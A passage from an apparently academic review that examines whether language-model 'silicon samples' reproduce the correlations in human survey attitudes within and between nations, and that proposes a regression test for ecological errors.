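Within countries: 0.6² × 0.90 = 0.324

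η²(model) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.324) = 0.024

When the persona included little more than the country's name, b fell to 0.22. If w stayed at 0.6, country would explain about 1.5% of the variation in the simulated answers (η² ≈ 0.015), compared with 10% in the real ones.

Randomness probably explains a large part of the conflict. About 95% of Qwen's variation within countries was random, so only 5% of the 0.324, or 0.016, reflected the persona. Without the random part, η² would be 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.016), or about a third, and country would look too important in Wang's data as well. The larger models in Chen and colleagues' study were much more consistent. When they answered the same American question twice, Sonnet changed only 1.1% of its answers and Haiku 2.6%.

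Removing randomness only from the model makes the comparison unfair, because real people also differ for reasons no persona records. A good simulation needs some variation the persona does not explain. Qwen had some, but not enough, and the larger models had very little.

Model size may push the results the same way. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, and when the models gave single answers, it had the lowest median index of the four models on each survey, at about +0.03. Given the small samples, even that figure may be mostly chance. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger models that predicted life satisfaction in the previous section also made countries too similar when their personas included many other facts.

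The studies also used different groups and prompts. The most extreme figures from Chen and colleagues concern political views in the United States, and a political label, unlike a country's name, is itself a statement of opinion. Their prompts explained the answer options, whereas most of Wang's used unlabelled scales, which may have made it harder for the models to distinguish between countries. Wang's countries were also all in or near Europe, while the World Values Survey covers a wider range of societies.

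Together, the studies suggest that larger models portray people with the same profile as too similar and often overstate the effect of a political or demographic label. The evidence that they exaggerate the differences between countries' averages is much weaker.

### Groups as outsiders imagine them

A model can also get the content of a group's views wrong. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models describe groups as members do or as outsiders imagine them. (Angelina Wang, the first author, is not the author of the European study.) Their human studies had 3,200 participants and covered 16 American groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. Four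 chat models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered as members of each group.

The team used several measures of similarity to compare the simulated answers with both sets of human answers. When the question was what life is like for someone in the group, the models' portrayals of people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' portrayals than to group members' own in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

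The effect depended on the group and the question. On political questions, simulated White people were closer to the outsiders' versions in only 15 of 48 comparisons. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

Wang and colleagues attribute models' tendency to portray groups as outsiders see them to the training text. Writers rarely state their own race or disability, so a text that mentions a group may well come from someone outside it. In support of this explanation, replacing the label "Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way.

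All four models also gave less varied answers than people did. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five answer categories. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output made its text incoherent before its answers became as varied as human ones.

Wang and colleagues blame this on training that rewards a model for predicting likely text. That part of their argument is less convincing, because a model scores best in such training when its probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of rare answers. All four models were further trained as chat assistants, which may have narrowed their answers, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

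*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a simulated answer as a caricature if software can distinguish it from the answer of an unspecified "person" and it exaggerates the features the model associates with the group at the expense of the topic. For example, when GPT-4 answered as a non-binary person on the topic of computers and electronics, it wrote about identity issues. Being distinguishable is not enough, because real groups differ on some topics. GPT-4 was most prone to caricature with political and marginalised groups and with general, uncontroversial topics.

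More recent models still do something similar when they write the personas themselves. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) collected self-descriptions from 126 Americans and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 describe people with matching demographics. Words such as "heritage" and "community" were distinctive of the models' texts for racial minorities, whereas the human participants of every race wrote mostly about work, family and other people. Race remained the main theme of the models' texts even when the prompt also gave the person's occupation, nationality and relationship status.

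Giving a model much more information about a specific person may not fix either problem. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave models rich data about real individuals, and the models' answers correlated with those individuals' answers at only 0.20 on average. The paper lists stereotyping and too little difference between individuals as separate distortions.

### Stereotypes of national character

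People also exaggerate national differences and can agree on a false stereotype. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, asked 3,989 people to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 personality traits. They compared these ratings with average scores from personality tests in which people had described themselves or someone they knew well.

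Any two raters agreed only modestly, with a typical correlation of 0.17. But averaging about 81 raters per culture cancelled out most of their individual differences and gave very stable national profiles, with a typical reliability of 0.94. These profiles were almost unrelated to the test results, as the median correlation across cultures between the perceived and measured level of a trait was 0.04.

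The perceived differences were also much larger than the measured ones. Raters placed the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian on conscientiousness, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. In ratings of real individuals, the largest difference between any two cultures was 8 points. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, likewise found only small differences in personality between 22 countries, in a sample of 130,602 people.

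Some stereotypes are more accurate. Terracciano and colleagues note that beliefs about how women and men differ in personality largely match measured differences, though they may exaggerate them. Beliefs about national character seem to have less basis in fact. Canadians describe their national character as almost the opposite of how Americans describe theirs, according to *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, but people in the two countries gave the same average ratings to compatriots they knew well.

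*National character stereotypes mirror language use* links the stereotypes of Canadians and Americans to the words people in the two countries use on Twitter. If that is right, a language model could learn a national stereotype from what a nation's own people write, as well as from what outsiders write about them. If the model's output then matched the stereotype, that would be poor evidence that the model describes the people accurately.

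These ratings are of personality, however, and a model's estimates of national values may be more accurate. Wang's models ranked countries moderately well on many survey questions.

A stereotype, even a badly wrong one, is not in itself an ecological fallacy, because it concerns the level of a trait rather than which traits go together. A model could make every simulated citizen far too traditional by the same amount and still get the correlation between tradition and generosity right.

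Exaggerating the differences between groups can, however, make simulated data look as if they contain the fallacy. In the invented survey of tradition and generosity, 10% of the variation in each value lies between nations, and the pooled correlation is +0.18. If a model reproduced the correlations between and within nations exactly but made people in the same nation so alike that this share rose to 66%, the pooled correlation would fall to −0.49, even though the two values would still be positively correlated within every nation.

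## Do simulated respondents connect their attitudes as real people do?

How simulated respondents combine their views depends partly on whether the model answers each question in a separate request or fills in the whole questionnaire at once.

### Questions asked one at a time

Suppose a model receives only a country's name and answers every question separately. Its answer to one question then has no influence on its answer to the next. This makes the covariance within every nation zero, so only the between-nation part of the earlier equation is left:

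cov(X, Y) = covariance of the national averages

The simulated data therefore contain only between-group correlation. Among simulated people from the same country, attitudes are uncorrelated except by chance, regardless of what the model has learned about real people there.

Two attitudes can be correlated across a pooled sample even if the model draws them independently within each nation. For example, 80% of people in a devout nation might be religious and 80% might oppose divorce, while both figures are 20% in a secular nation of equal size. Independent draws would give both views to 64% of the devout nation's simulated citizens (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of the secular nation's (0.2 × 0.2), or 34% of everyone. Half of all the simulated people hold each view, so 25% would hold both if the views were unrelated overall. The covariance is therefore 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. All of it comes from the difference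 between the nations, whose figures each lie 30 points from the overall 50% (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Each answer has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the pooled correlation is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

The pooled correlation can even have the wrong sign. In the invented survey of tradition and generosity, real answers correlate at +0.3 within nations and +0.13 overall. A model that matched every national distribution perfectly but drew the answers to the two questions separately would produce correlations of 0 within nations and −0.13 overall. A researcher who pooled the simulated answers would conclude that traditional people are less generous, just as someone committing the ecological fallacy would. The error would come from how the researcher collected the answers, since the model would have made no inference about individuals.

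### What a detailed persona changes

Most personas contain more than a country. The same equation applies to them, with the persona in place of the nation. Simulated people with identical personas give uncorrelated answers, so every correlation in the data comes from differences between personas:

r(simulated) = ηx · ηy · r(between personas)

Here η² is the share of the variation in an answer that the persona accounts for. Among real people this share is usually small. In Wang's regression, five background facts explained about 4% of the variation within a European country, so differences in background could contribute at most about 0.04 to the correlation between two answers. If the persona accounts for 70% of the variation in a model's answers, those differences could contribute up to 0.70. Asking each question separately can therefore make simulated people either incoherent or much too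 consistent, depending on how strongly the persona influences the answers.

An early experiment found connections that were too weak with one kind of persona and too strong with another. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 personality questionnaires, one question per request. When the personas listed mostly demographic facts about real people in a British survey, only 3 of 13 personality scales reached the usual alpha threshold of 0.70 for GPT-3.5, and 4 for GPT-4. When the personas were four or five random sentences of self-description, nearly all the scales reached 0.70, but the correlations between different personality traits were much higher than in people. A likely reason is that age and occupation are weak clues to whether someone is anxious or outgoing, so nothing kept the answers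 consistent, whereas a self-description can influence many answers at once.

In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) asked models whether a survey participant would believe a false claim about health, climate or politics, and in a separate request whether the participant would share it. Here too, the answers to separate questions were too consistent, with a stronger link between belief and willingness to share than among real participants. For real participants, the correlation was between 0.34 and 0.61, depending on the survey.

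The two requests shared only the profile and the claim, so the excess must come from one of those. Choi and colleagues found signs that it came from the profile, which included attitudes such as trust in science. Regressions on the profile explained only 4 to 23% of the variation in real answers but considerably more in simulated ones. The model could produce this excess consistency just by relying too heavily on the profile, even if it had learned no wrong correlations.

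### One person, one questionnaire

When a model fills in a questionnaire in sequence, it writes each answer with the earlier ones in view. The probability that a simulated German gives answers X and Y is then

P(X and Y | Germany) = P(X | Germany) × P(Y | X, Germany)

The last term is the model's prediction of how a German who answered X would answer Y. It may reflect what the model has learned about Germans, a pattern across nations, or a stereotype of someone whose opinions all fit together. A model can thus commit the ecological fallacy about people from the same country only if its context includes information about the individual, such as an earlier answer or a persona that states one of the values.

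Two audits tested language models on a Lithuanian workplace survey of 263 employees, which had 68 questions on attitudes to change, engagement and performance. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real employees and scored the simulated answers from 0 to 1 on how well they reproduced the distributions, correlations and other properties of the real ones. The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers from real data, scored 0.82 using data from other employees.

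The models usually got the direction of relationships right, but they also produced relationships that were absent from the employees' data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined seven sets of three measures for which the real data showed no significant effect of one measure on another through the third. On average, the models produced a significant effect in four of the seven. A researcher who tested a false theory on this simulated sample could easily confirm it. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) therefore recommends counting it as a failure when simulated data have a cleaner structure than human data.

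The follow-up audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), compared 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on an answer scale, with 47 models that write out all 68 answers in one text. Decision models receive many questions in one request but appear to answer each almost independently. One of them gave the same answer 98% of the time when the questions for each profile were split across three requests.

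The table includes the share of variation captured by the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variation. With 68 questions, that share would be about 1.5% if the questions were unrelated and 31% if every pair correlated at 0.3. The last column shows how much more strongly questions about the same trait correlate than questions about different traits. The medians for decision models are calculated from the audit's individual results.

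| | Average correlation between questions | First component's share | Extra correlation within a trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 263 employees | 0.22 | 28% | 0.16 |
| The 100 simulated employees' real answers | 0.25 | 33% | 0.15 |
| Text-writing models, median | 0.36 | 49% | 0.17 |
| Decision models, median | 0.28 | 37% | 0.11 |

The models that wrote out their answers produced correlations that were too strong, by about the same amount within traits as between them, as if every answer depended partly on whether the employee was generally contented. Decision models came closer to the right overall level of correlation but separated traits less well, because a profile tended to shift nearly all of a person's answers in the same direction.

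Decision models also show the effect of independent answers directly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė converted the models' probabilities into answers in several ways. Drawing each answer at random from its probabilities made the distributions more realistic, but every model reproduced the human pattern of correlations less well than when they rounded its average answer. For seven of the 14 models, the score for matching that pattern fell by more than half. They also drew random answers from a regression trained on real employees' profiles and answers. Its correlations matched the human pattern at only 0.03, so the profiles alone account for almost none of that pattern.

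GPT-6 Luna's correlations matched the human pattern at 0.57 when it wrote out its answers and at 0.34 when it was used as a decision model. This fits the idea that seeing earlier answers helps, but the prompts and access routes also differed, and the two versions may not be the same underlying model.

Because everyone in this survey worked in Lithuania, the audits can show that models are too consistent, but not why. A model might exaggerate a correlation that holds among Lithuanians, or it might apply to individuals a stronger correlation that holds between countries. Distinguishing these explanations requires answers from several countries, such as the World Values Survey data that Williams and colleagues used, which the next section covers.

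### Constraint in American opinion

Constraint is how strongly a person's attitude on one issue predicts their attitudes on others. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared constraint in 28 models with constraint in the 2024 General Social Survey, using 52 attitude questions.

They used polychoric correlations, which are designed for answers with a few ordered categories. The method assumes that each answer reflects a continuous, normally distributed opinion, with cut-off points that separate "agree" from "strongly agree" and so on, and estimates the correlation between the underlying opinions. Coarse categories weaken ordinary correlations. For example, if two opinions correlate at 0.5 and a survey splits each into yes or no at the midpoint, the answers correlate at only 0.33.

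Barrie and Cerina then summarised each table of correlations by the first component's share of variance and by effective dependence. Effective dependence uses the table's determinant, which is 1 when no attitudes are correlated and 0 when at least one can be predicted perfectly from the others. For two attitudes the determinant is 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.75 and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.19. Effective dependence captures links that the first component misses, such as a cluster of attitudes about crime that is unrelated to the main division between left and right.

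Constraint was substantially higher in the models than in people. The models also put too much weight on the main dimension of American opinion and lacked some of the smaller ones. When Barrie and Cerina held the persona's traits fixed, constraint fell much more in the models than in people, so differences between kinds of people accounted for a larger share of constraint in the models.

That sounds like between-group correlations taking the place of within-group ones, with demographic groups instead of nations. But a model could produce the same pattern while getting both correlations exactly right. In this invented example, the only error is in how much the traits matter:

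| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each attitude explained by traits | 10% | 60% |
| Correlation between groups with different traits | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation among people with the same traits | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Overall correlation | 0.22 | 0.54 |

Holding the traits fixed lowers the correlation from 0.22 to 0.15 in people and from 0.54 to 0.15 in the model. The model is too consistent overall, and its consistency falls more, even though it has not substituted between-group correlations for those among individuals. The exaggerated effect of group labels described in the previous section would be enough to produce this pattern. To detect a substitution, researchers would have to check whether the correlations that remain among simulated people with the same traits resemble those among real people or those between groups.

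### How much of the excess comes from party?

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) came closer to separating the explanations. It started from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged have a consistent ideology. Simulated Americans were more ideologically consistent than real ones. Across three surveys and three models, their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers.

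GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest figures in both ranges and was the only model to answer all the questions in one request. The study can't show whether using a single request caused the larger figures, because the other two were different, much smaller models.

Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers from those two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, so that Democrats, independents and Republicans each matched their real counterparts' distribution of answers to every question. They also built a comparison sample without a language model by drawing each answer independently from the real distribution for the person's party. The figures below are the average strength of correlations between issues in a survey with 14 questions on five issues, with real people set at 1.

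| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers | 1.73 | 2.80 |
| Simulated answers adjusted to match each party | 1.21 | 2.03 |
| Independent draws for each party, no model | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The last row contains only between-party correlation, and it is about half as strong as the correlation among real people. Even half is probably an overestimate, because the measure ignores whether correlations are positive or negative and so counts chance correlations as real ones. If a model replaced within-party correlations with between-party ones while keeping each party's answers realistic, its simulated Americans would have less consistent attitudes than real Americans.

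Gemma has the opposite problem. After the adjustment, its party averages are right but its correlations are still twice as strong as they should be, so the remaining excess lies among people in the same party. For Gemma and Qwen, Bang and colleagues drew each answer separately once the persona was fixed, so this excess can only come from parts of the persona other than party. Those parts were age, gender, race, education, whether someone was liberal or conservative, and how strongly they identified with a party. If conservative Republicans differed too sharply from moderate ones on every issue, that would produce this excess. The excessive consistency within parties may therefore also be an exaggerated difference between ideological groups.

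A realistic level of correlation can also be an accident. When each persona included a life story, Qwen's correlations between issues were 1.02 times the human level. But the simulated people were only 43% as reliable as real ones, meaning that they often gave a different answer when asked again. Random variation in answers weakens correlations, and here it happened to offset correlations that would otherwise have been too strong. When Bang and colleagues made the answers as stable as real people's, the correlations rose to 1.65 times the human level. They propose a different kind of persona to fix this, described in a later section.

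### Philosophers who are too predictable

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had seven models simulate 277 professional philosophers, using details such as each philosopher's specialities and education. The philosophers had answered some of 100 philosophical questions, on subjects from free will to capital punishment. Six principal components captured 22.4% of the variation in the philosophers' answers and 28 to 34% in the models'.

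Much of the consistency seems to come from the speciality label. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, the strongest correlation between any background feature and any view was 0.29. In GPT-5.1's simulations, the strongest was 0.93, between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding that personal identity is biological. Across four of the models, simulated specialists were on average 43 percentage points more likely than others to hold this view. The gap among the 277 real philosophers was 11 points, which could be due to chance. The models also exaggerated other associations that were real. In the large survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, compared with 69 points in the simulations.

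These results show that labels affect the simulated answers too strongly, much as party does in the American simulations. They are weaker evidence about whether the models connect one view to another correctly. Shi and Haupt compared the correlations between questions in the simulated and real data and found almost no resemblance, with a match of at most 0.16. But the philosophers left 81% of the questions unanswered. If they had skipped questions at random, only about ten people would have answered both questions in an average pair. Correlations based on ten people are mostly noise, so even a perfect simulation would match them poorly.

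### Models often predict which attitudes go together

The best evidence that models connect attitudes as people do comes from asking them about associations more directly. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, surveyed 376 Americans on 64 statements about politics, society and daily life. They then told GPT-4o how a person had answered one statement and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another, for every pair of statements and each of the five possible answers.

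The associations between attitudes in GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.77 with those among the real respondents. Similar wording explains little of this, because the correlation was still 0.72 for pairs of statements with little surface similarity. In one such pair, wanting the government to prioritise climate change and thinking that more guns are bad for society correlate at 0.58 among real people. GPT-4o also used such links to predict individuals' answers. Given a person's answers to eight dissimilar statements, it predicted their exact answer to another statement 42% of the time, compared with 46% for a statistical model trained on the survey and 29% by chance.

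GPT-4o's associations looked far too strong. Most were close to −1 or +1, while the human ones ran from −0.65 to 0.76. This is partly because the method recorded only a single best guess for each known answer. Suppose people's answers to two statements have a correlation of 0.3. For people who answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to one statement, a sensible forecaster might guess 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 for the other, and those guesses correlate with the known answers at 0.89. Best guesses leave out the variation between people, just as regional averages did in Robinson's census data. The extreme values therefore do not show that GPT-4o would predict such consistency if it had to account for that variation. But anyone who used its best guesses as simulated answers would get respondents who are much too consistent.

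When GPT-4o ranked associations wrongly, it tended to overrate links between statements that sounded alike but were only weakly related among people, and to underrate links between statements that sounded different but were strongly related. Neither a between-group correlation nor a general excess of consistency would explain this reliance on wording.

Ma and Powell show that a model can rank associations within one country quite well, which it could not do from national averages alone. But a model that had learned only what Democrats and Republicans typically think could get much of the ranking right, so the result does not show how well GPT-4o connects attitudes among people in the same party. The United States is also an easy case, because Americans write so much about their own politics. A model has less text about how attitudes combine among Indonesians, for example, so it may be more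 likely to fall back on what it has learned about countries as a whole.

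## How could one show that a model has made the ecological error?

If a model had made the ecological error, values would correlate among its simulated people from one nation as they do across national averages, in cases where they correlate differently among real people from that nation. Detecting this requires comparing the correlations among the simulated people, among real people from the same nation, and across the averages of many nations. Existing benchmarks compare at most two of these three sets.

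### Correlations across ten groups

Williams and colleagues tested whether conditioned models reproduce the correlations in the World Values Survey. They used 193 questions and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. They conditioned the small model Phi-3 Mini either with a persona prompt for each group or with OpinionGPT's adapters, which are add-on weights.

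| | Distance from real answer shares | Match with real correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 0.198 | 0.090 |
| Persona prompts | 0.219 | 0.158 |
| Survey averages shuffled between groups | – | −0.004 |
| One half of the survey against the other | – | 0.999 |

The adapters came closer than the prompts to the real marginal distributions. The prompts did slightly better on correlations, where a perfect score is 1, but both methods were far below the ceiling of 0.999. When the team combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the prompts' correlation score rose to 0.240 and the adapters' fell to about zero.

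These are correlations between groups. Williams and colleagues averaged the answers to each question within each of the ten groups, then correlated every pair of questions across the groups, leaving out 18 questions whose answers have no order. The remaining 175 questions make 15,225 pairs, and each correlation uses ten data points. Even with ten independent groups, two unrelated questions could easily correlate at 0.6 by chance. These groups also overlap, since a left-wing German woman born in 1970 counts towards four of the averages.

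The ceiling is so high because each group has many people, so splitting the survey in half barely changes the averages. The high ceiling shows that the correlations are stable for these ten groups, but they might be quite different for other groups.

A model could reach that ceiling without getting anything right about individuals. It would only need the correct average for each group, even if its simulated Germans' values were uncorrelated. Those values could correlate only by chance, because the models answered every question in a separate request. A model that had learned exactly how values combine among Germans but had the wrong group averages would score badly.

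Williams and colleagues introduce their method with an example about individuals, in which people who consider family important also value respect for authority. But they acknowledge that sampling each answer independently forced them to average by group, "losing some distributional information". Using the resulting scores as evidence about individuals would therefore be an ecological fallacy. They suggest a "trajectory-based" alternative in which each answer depends on the earlier ones. The model would then produce a full set of answers for each simulated respondent, and researchers could correlate answers across respondents.

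### Scoring a model as a country

Another group of benchmarks treats a model as if it were a nation and gives it Hofstede's questionnaire. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the 24 questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, averaged five runs, and applied Hofstede's formulas. The formula for power distance, for example, is

35 × (average of question 7 − average of question 2) + 25 × (average of question 20 − average of question 23) + a constant

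They then checked whether the models ranked the United States, China and the Arab countries in the right order on each dimension. When GPT-4 answered as a person from each place, its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the real ones. Three places can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be exactly right one time in six.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used larger samples of 50 simulated surveys per model and country. Naming a country in the prompt brought seven of the eight models closer overall to the published scores of the six countries tested. But when the prompt named France, every model's scores were closer to the American scores than to the French ones.

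Neither study can reveal an ecological error, because the formulas use only averages. Shuffling the answers to each question among the 50 simulated French surveys would remove every correlation within France but leave all six scores unchanged. The scores are also hard to interpret because people's answers to the questions behind some of Hofstede's scales correlated poorly across countries.

A good score on one dimension may not carry over to the others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had five models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries, with 13 per model. They clustered the countries using all six dimensions, then using only some. With few dimensions, the clusters matched those from the full set hardly better than chance. Agreement rose as they added dimensions, but some of that rise is automatic because the partial and full sets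 then share most of their data.

The same was true of the published human scores, as expected, because separate dimensions are only useful if one does not predict the others. The finding concerns relationships between national scores, so it does not show how models combine values within a nation. But it suggests that a test for the ecological error should cover many kinds of values, because a model that passes on religion and family might fail on work and politics.

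### Do a model's groups add up?

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) checks whether a model's answers for a large group agree with its answers for the smaller groups inside it. In a real survey they must agree, because women's answers are the combined answers of Black women, white women and so on. A model's answers may not, because it answers for each persona in a separate request.

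Researchers asked GPT-4 and three Llama models about abortion and immigration, using 395 personas that combined sex, race, education and religion. On abortion, GPT-4's accuracy for women was about 0.5 when the persona gave only the sex. It fell to about 0.35 when the researchers simulated the detailed personas and weighted each by its share of the population.

That drop may be less serious than it looks. Accuracy here is the chance that a random simulated answer matches a random real one, so always giving the most popular answer maximises it. About half of the Americans surveyed said that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. A model that always gave this answer would score about 0.5, while one that exactly reproduced the survey's overall distribution would score only about 0.33.

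The most common answer changed with the level of detail in the personas, which is better evidence of inconsistency. With detailed personas, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly answered that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Only 23% of the people surveyed chose that option. With less detailed personas, the models mostly gave the more permissive answer.

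Li and colleagues also warn that a model can pass this check by giving nearly every persona the same answer. Three of the four models did this on immigration, which is probably why the results for different levels of detail agreed better there. The check also takes one question at a time, so a model could pass it even if every correlation between questions were wrong. Researchers could extend it to pairs of answers by testing whether their correlation among simulated Germans equals the one obtained by combining detailed German personas. A mismatch would show that the model represents Germans inconsistently, though a consistent representation could still be wrong.

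### Measuring a whole structure of values

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a Q-sort, which makes people rank values against one another. In the study, 35 people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number of places in each column. Twelve models ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings. The researchers then mapped the statements using the differences between people, and made a separate map for each model using the differences between its runs.

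The maps had little in common. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model reached 0.372 after the researchers had rotated the maps to fit. The distances between statements on one map correlated with those on the other at 0.176 at best. Two models produced the same ranking every time, so there was no variation to map.

This measures value structure but doesn't separate differences between nations from differences within them. The 35 participants lived in 22 countries, fewer than two per country on average, so their map mixes the two. The models received no nationality, and each model's map describes how that model varies from run to run. A low score could therefore come from an ecological error, from another error in structure, or from repeated runs being a poor substitute for different people.

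In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) came closer to what Williams and colleagues suggest. He asked four small models 143 questions based on the World Values Survey, with all the questions in each conversation, and treated each conversation as one respondent. This let him correlate answers across conversations and compare those correlations with the ones among real people in each of six countries.

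When Mistral explained its reasoning before answering, it had the most accurate averages for the United States of any version but one of the worst correlation structures. Its averages were about as close to the American ones as some Western countries' averages are to each other. But its correlations between values were 1.62 away from the American ones on Libovický's measure, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Its correlations were also much stronger overall than those of real people. Libovický did not compare them with correlations between national averages, so they could exaggerate how Americans combine values or reflect a pattern that holds only between countries.

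Comparing whole tables of correlations can also miss large errors. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) simulated American respondents without a language model by drawing every answer independently, so the answers were unrelated. On one summary measure of correlations, these simulated respondents still scored about as well as one half of the real respondents did when compared with the other half. Small samples may be the reason, since each simulated group had 100 members and chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction at that size, enough to hide many real ones.

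Kumagae and Kaneko therefore measured the distance from each real person's full set of answers to the nearest simulated person's, relative to the distance to the nearest other real person's. A score of 1 means that the simulated people resemble real ones as well as another human sample would. In the American part of the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, the independent draws 1.16, and a Gaussian copula fitted to the real answers 1.04. Both baselines had the advantage of the real answers, but the independent draws contained no information about how Americans' opinions fit together, which the models were supposed to have.

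### A proposal for a direct test

No published study appears to have compared simulated within-nation correlations with human correlations both within and between nations. Wang had suitable data but correlated simulated answers only with real answers to the same question, and did not correlate answers to two different questions. Bang and colleagues review several earlier comparisons of simulated and human correlations, but none that compares within-nation correlations with between-nation ones. What follows is therefore a proposal.

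The test needs pairs of values that correlate in one direction among individuals and in the opposite direction across nations. Authority and humility are a natural candidate, since Schwartz found that they correlate negatively among individuals and positively across nations. Researchers could find others by calculating both correlations for every pair of questions in a large survey. With 66 countries, two unrelated questions can correlate at up to about 0.24 across nations by chance, so a pair should qualify only if its correlation across nations is well above that and keeps its sign in a second set of countries.

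It also needs pairs whose two correlations have the same sign. If the signs were always opposite, the effects of the within-nation and between-nation correlations would be hard to separate in a regression. Using equal numbers of pairs with each combination of signs, and correlations of similar strength, would solve this.

The model would then simulate perhaps 1,000 people from each of several nations. Each would answer the whole questionnaire in one conversation, with the questions in random order and the earlier answers visible. The persona should include only nationality. If it also included age, religion or education, the model could exaggerate differences between those groups and create correlations that have nothing to do with nations. A sample of 1,000 keeps chance correlations below about 0.06, compared with 0.28 for the 50 surveys that Luther and Brown used.

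For each nation and each pair of questions, the researchers would calculate the correlation among the simulated people and fit

simulated correlation = k + u · (human correlation within the nation) + v · (human correlation between nations) + error

The constant k captures any general tendency to give high or low numbers. The weight u measures how closely the simulated people follow their real compatriots, and v how closely they follow the pattern between nations. A perfect simulation would have u = 1 and v = 0.

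### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations of wrong correlations predict different results. This invented example has four pairs of questions, with human correlations of 0.3 in strength within the nation and 0.6 between nations:

| Human, within | Human, between | Ecological substitution | Real structure doubled | Independent answers | One scale misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
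| +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
| −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |
| −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |

Substitution and exaggeration give identical results in the top and bottom rows, so finding excessive consistency does not distinguish them. Their results differ in the middle rows. Complete substitution would give u = 0 and v = 1, while doubling the real structure would give u = 2 and v = 0. A model that partly relied on between-nation patterns would give intermediate values, and a v clearly above zero would be the evidence of ecological error.

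Counting dimensions would not distinguish exaggeration from substitution. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that simulated answers to 15 attitude questions varied along about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real people. Exaggeration would reduce the number because stronger correlations leave people fewer ways to differ. Substitution would also reduce it wherever values correlate more strongly between nations than within them. Exaggeration has more support so far, including Chen and colleagues' finding that political labels had an excessive effect, but none of that evidence compares it with substitution.

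Independent answers would make both weights zero. Putting the questionnaire in one conversation should prevent this, unless the model ignores its earlier answers.

Misread scales are harder to recognise from the weights. If the model reversed one question in every pair, u would be −1. If it reversed one question in about half the pairs, the errors would roughly cancel. Both weights could then be near zero, as they would be if the answers were independent, even though the individual correlations would be far from zero.

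However, the signs of the correlations can sometimes distinguish misreading from substitution. When a model reverses a question, that question's correlations with all correctly read questions change sign. Among any three questions, reversing one changes the signs of two of the three correlations. Reversing two also changes two, because the correlation between the reversed questions flips twice. Reversing all three changes none. Consistent misreading can therefore never give exactly one of the three correlations the wrong sign, whereas substitution can. In the earlier example of three invented values with identical maps at both levels, only one correlation had opposite signs within and between nations, so substitution would get only that sign wrong.

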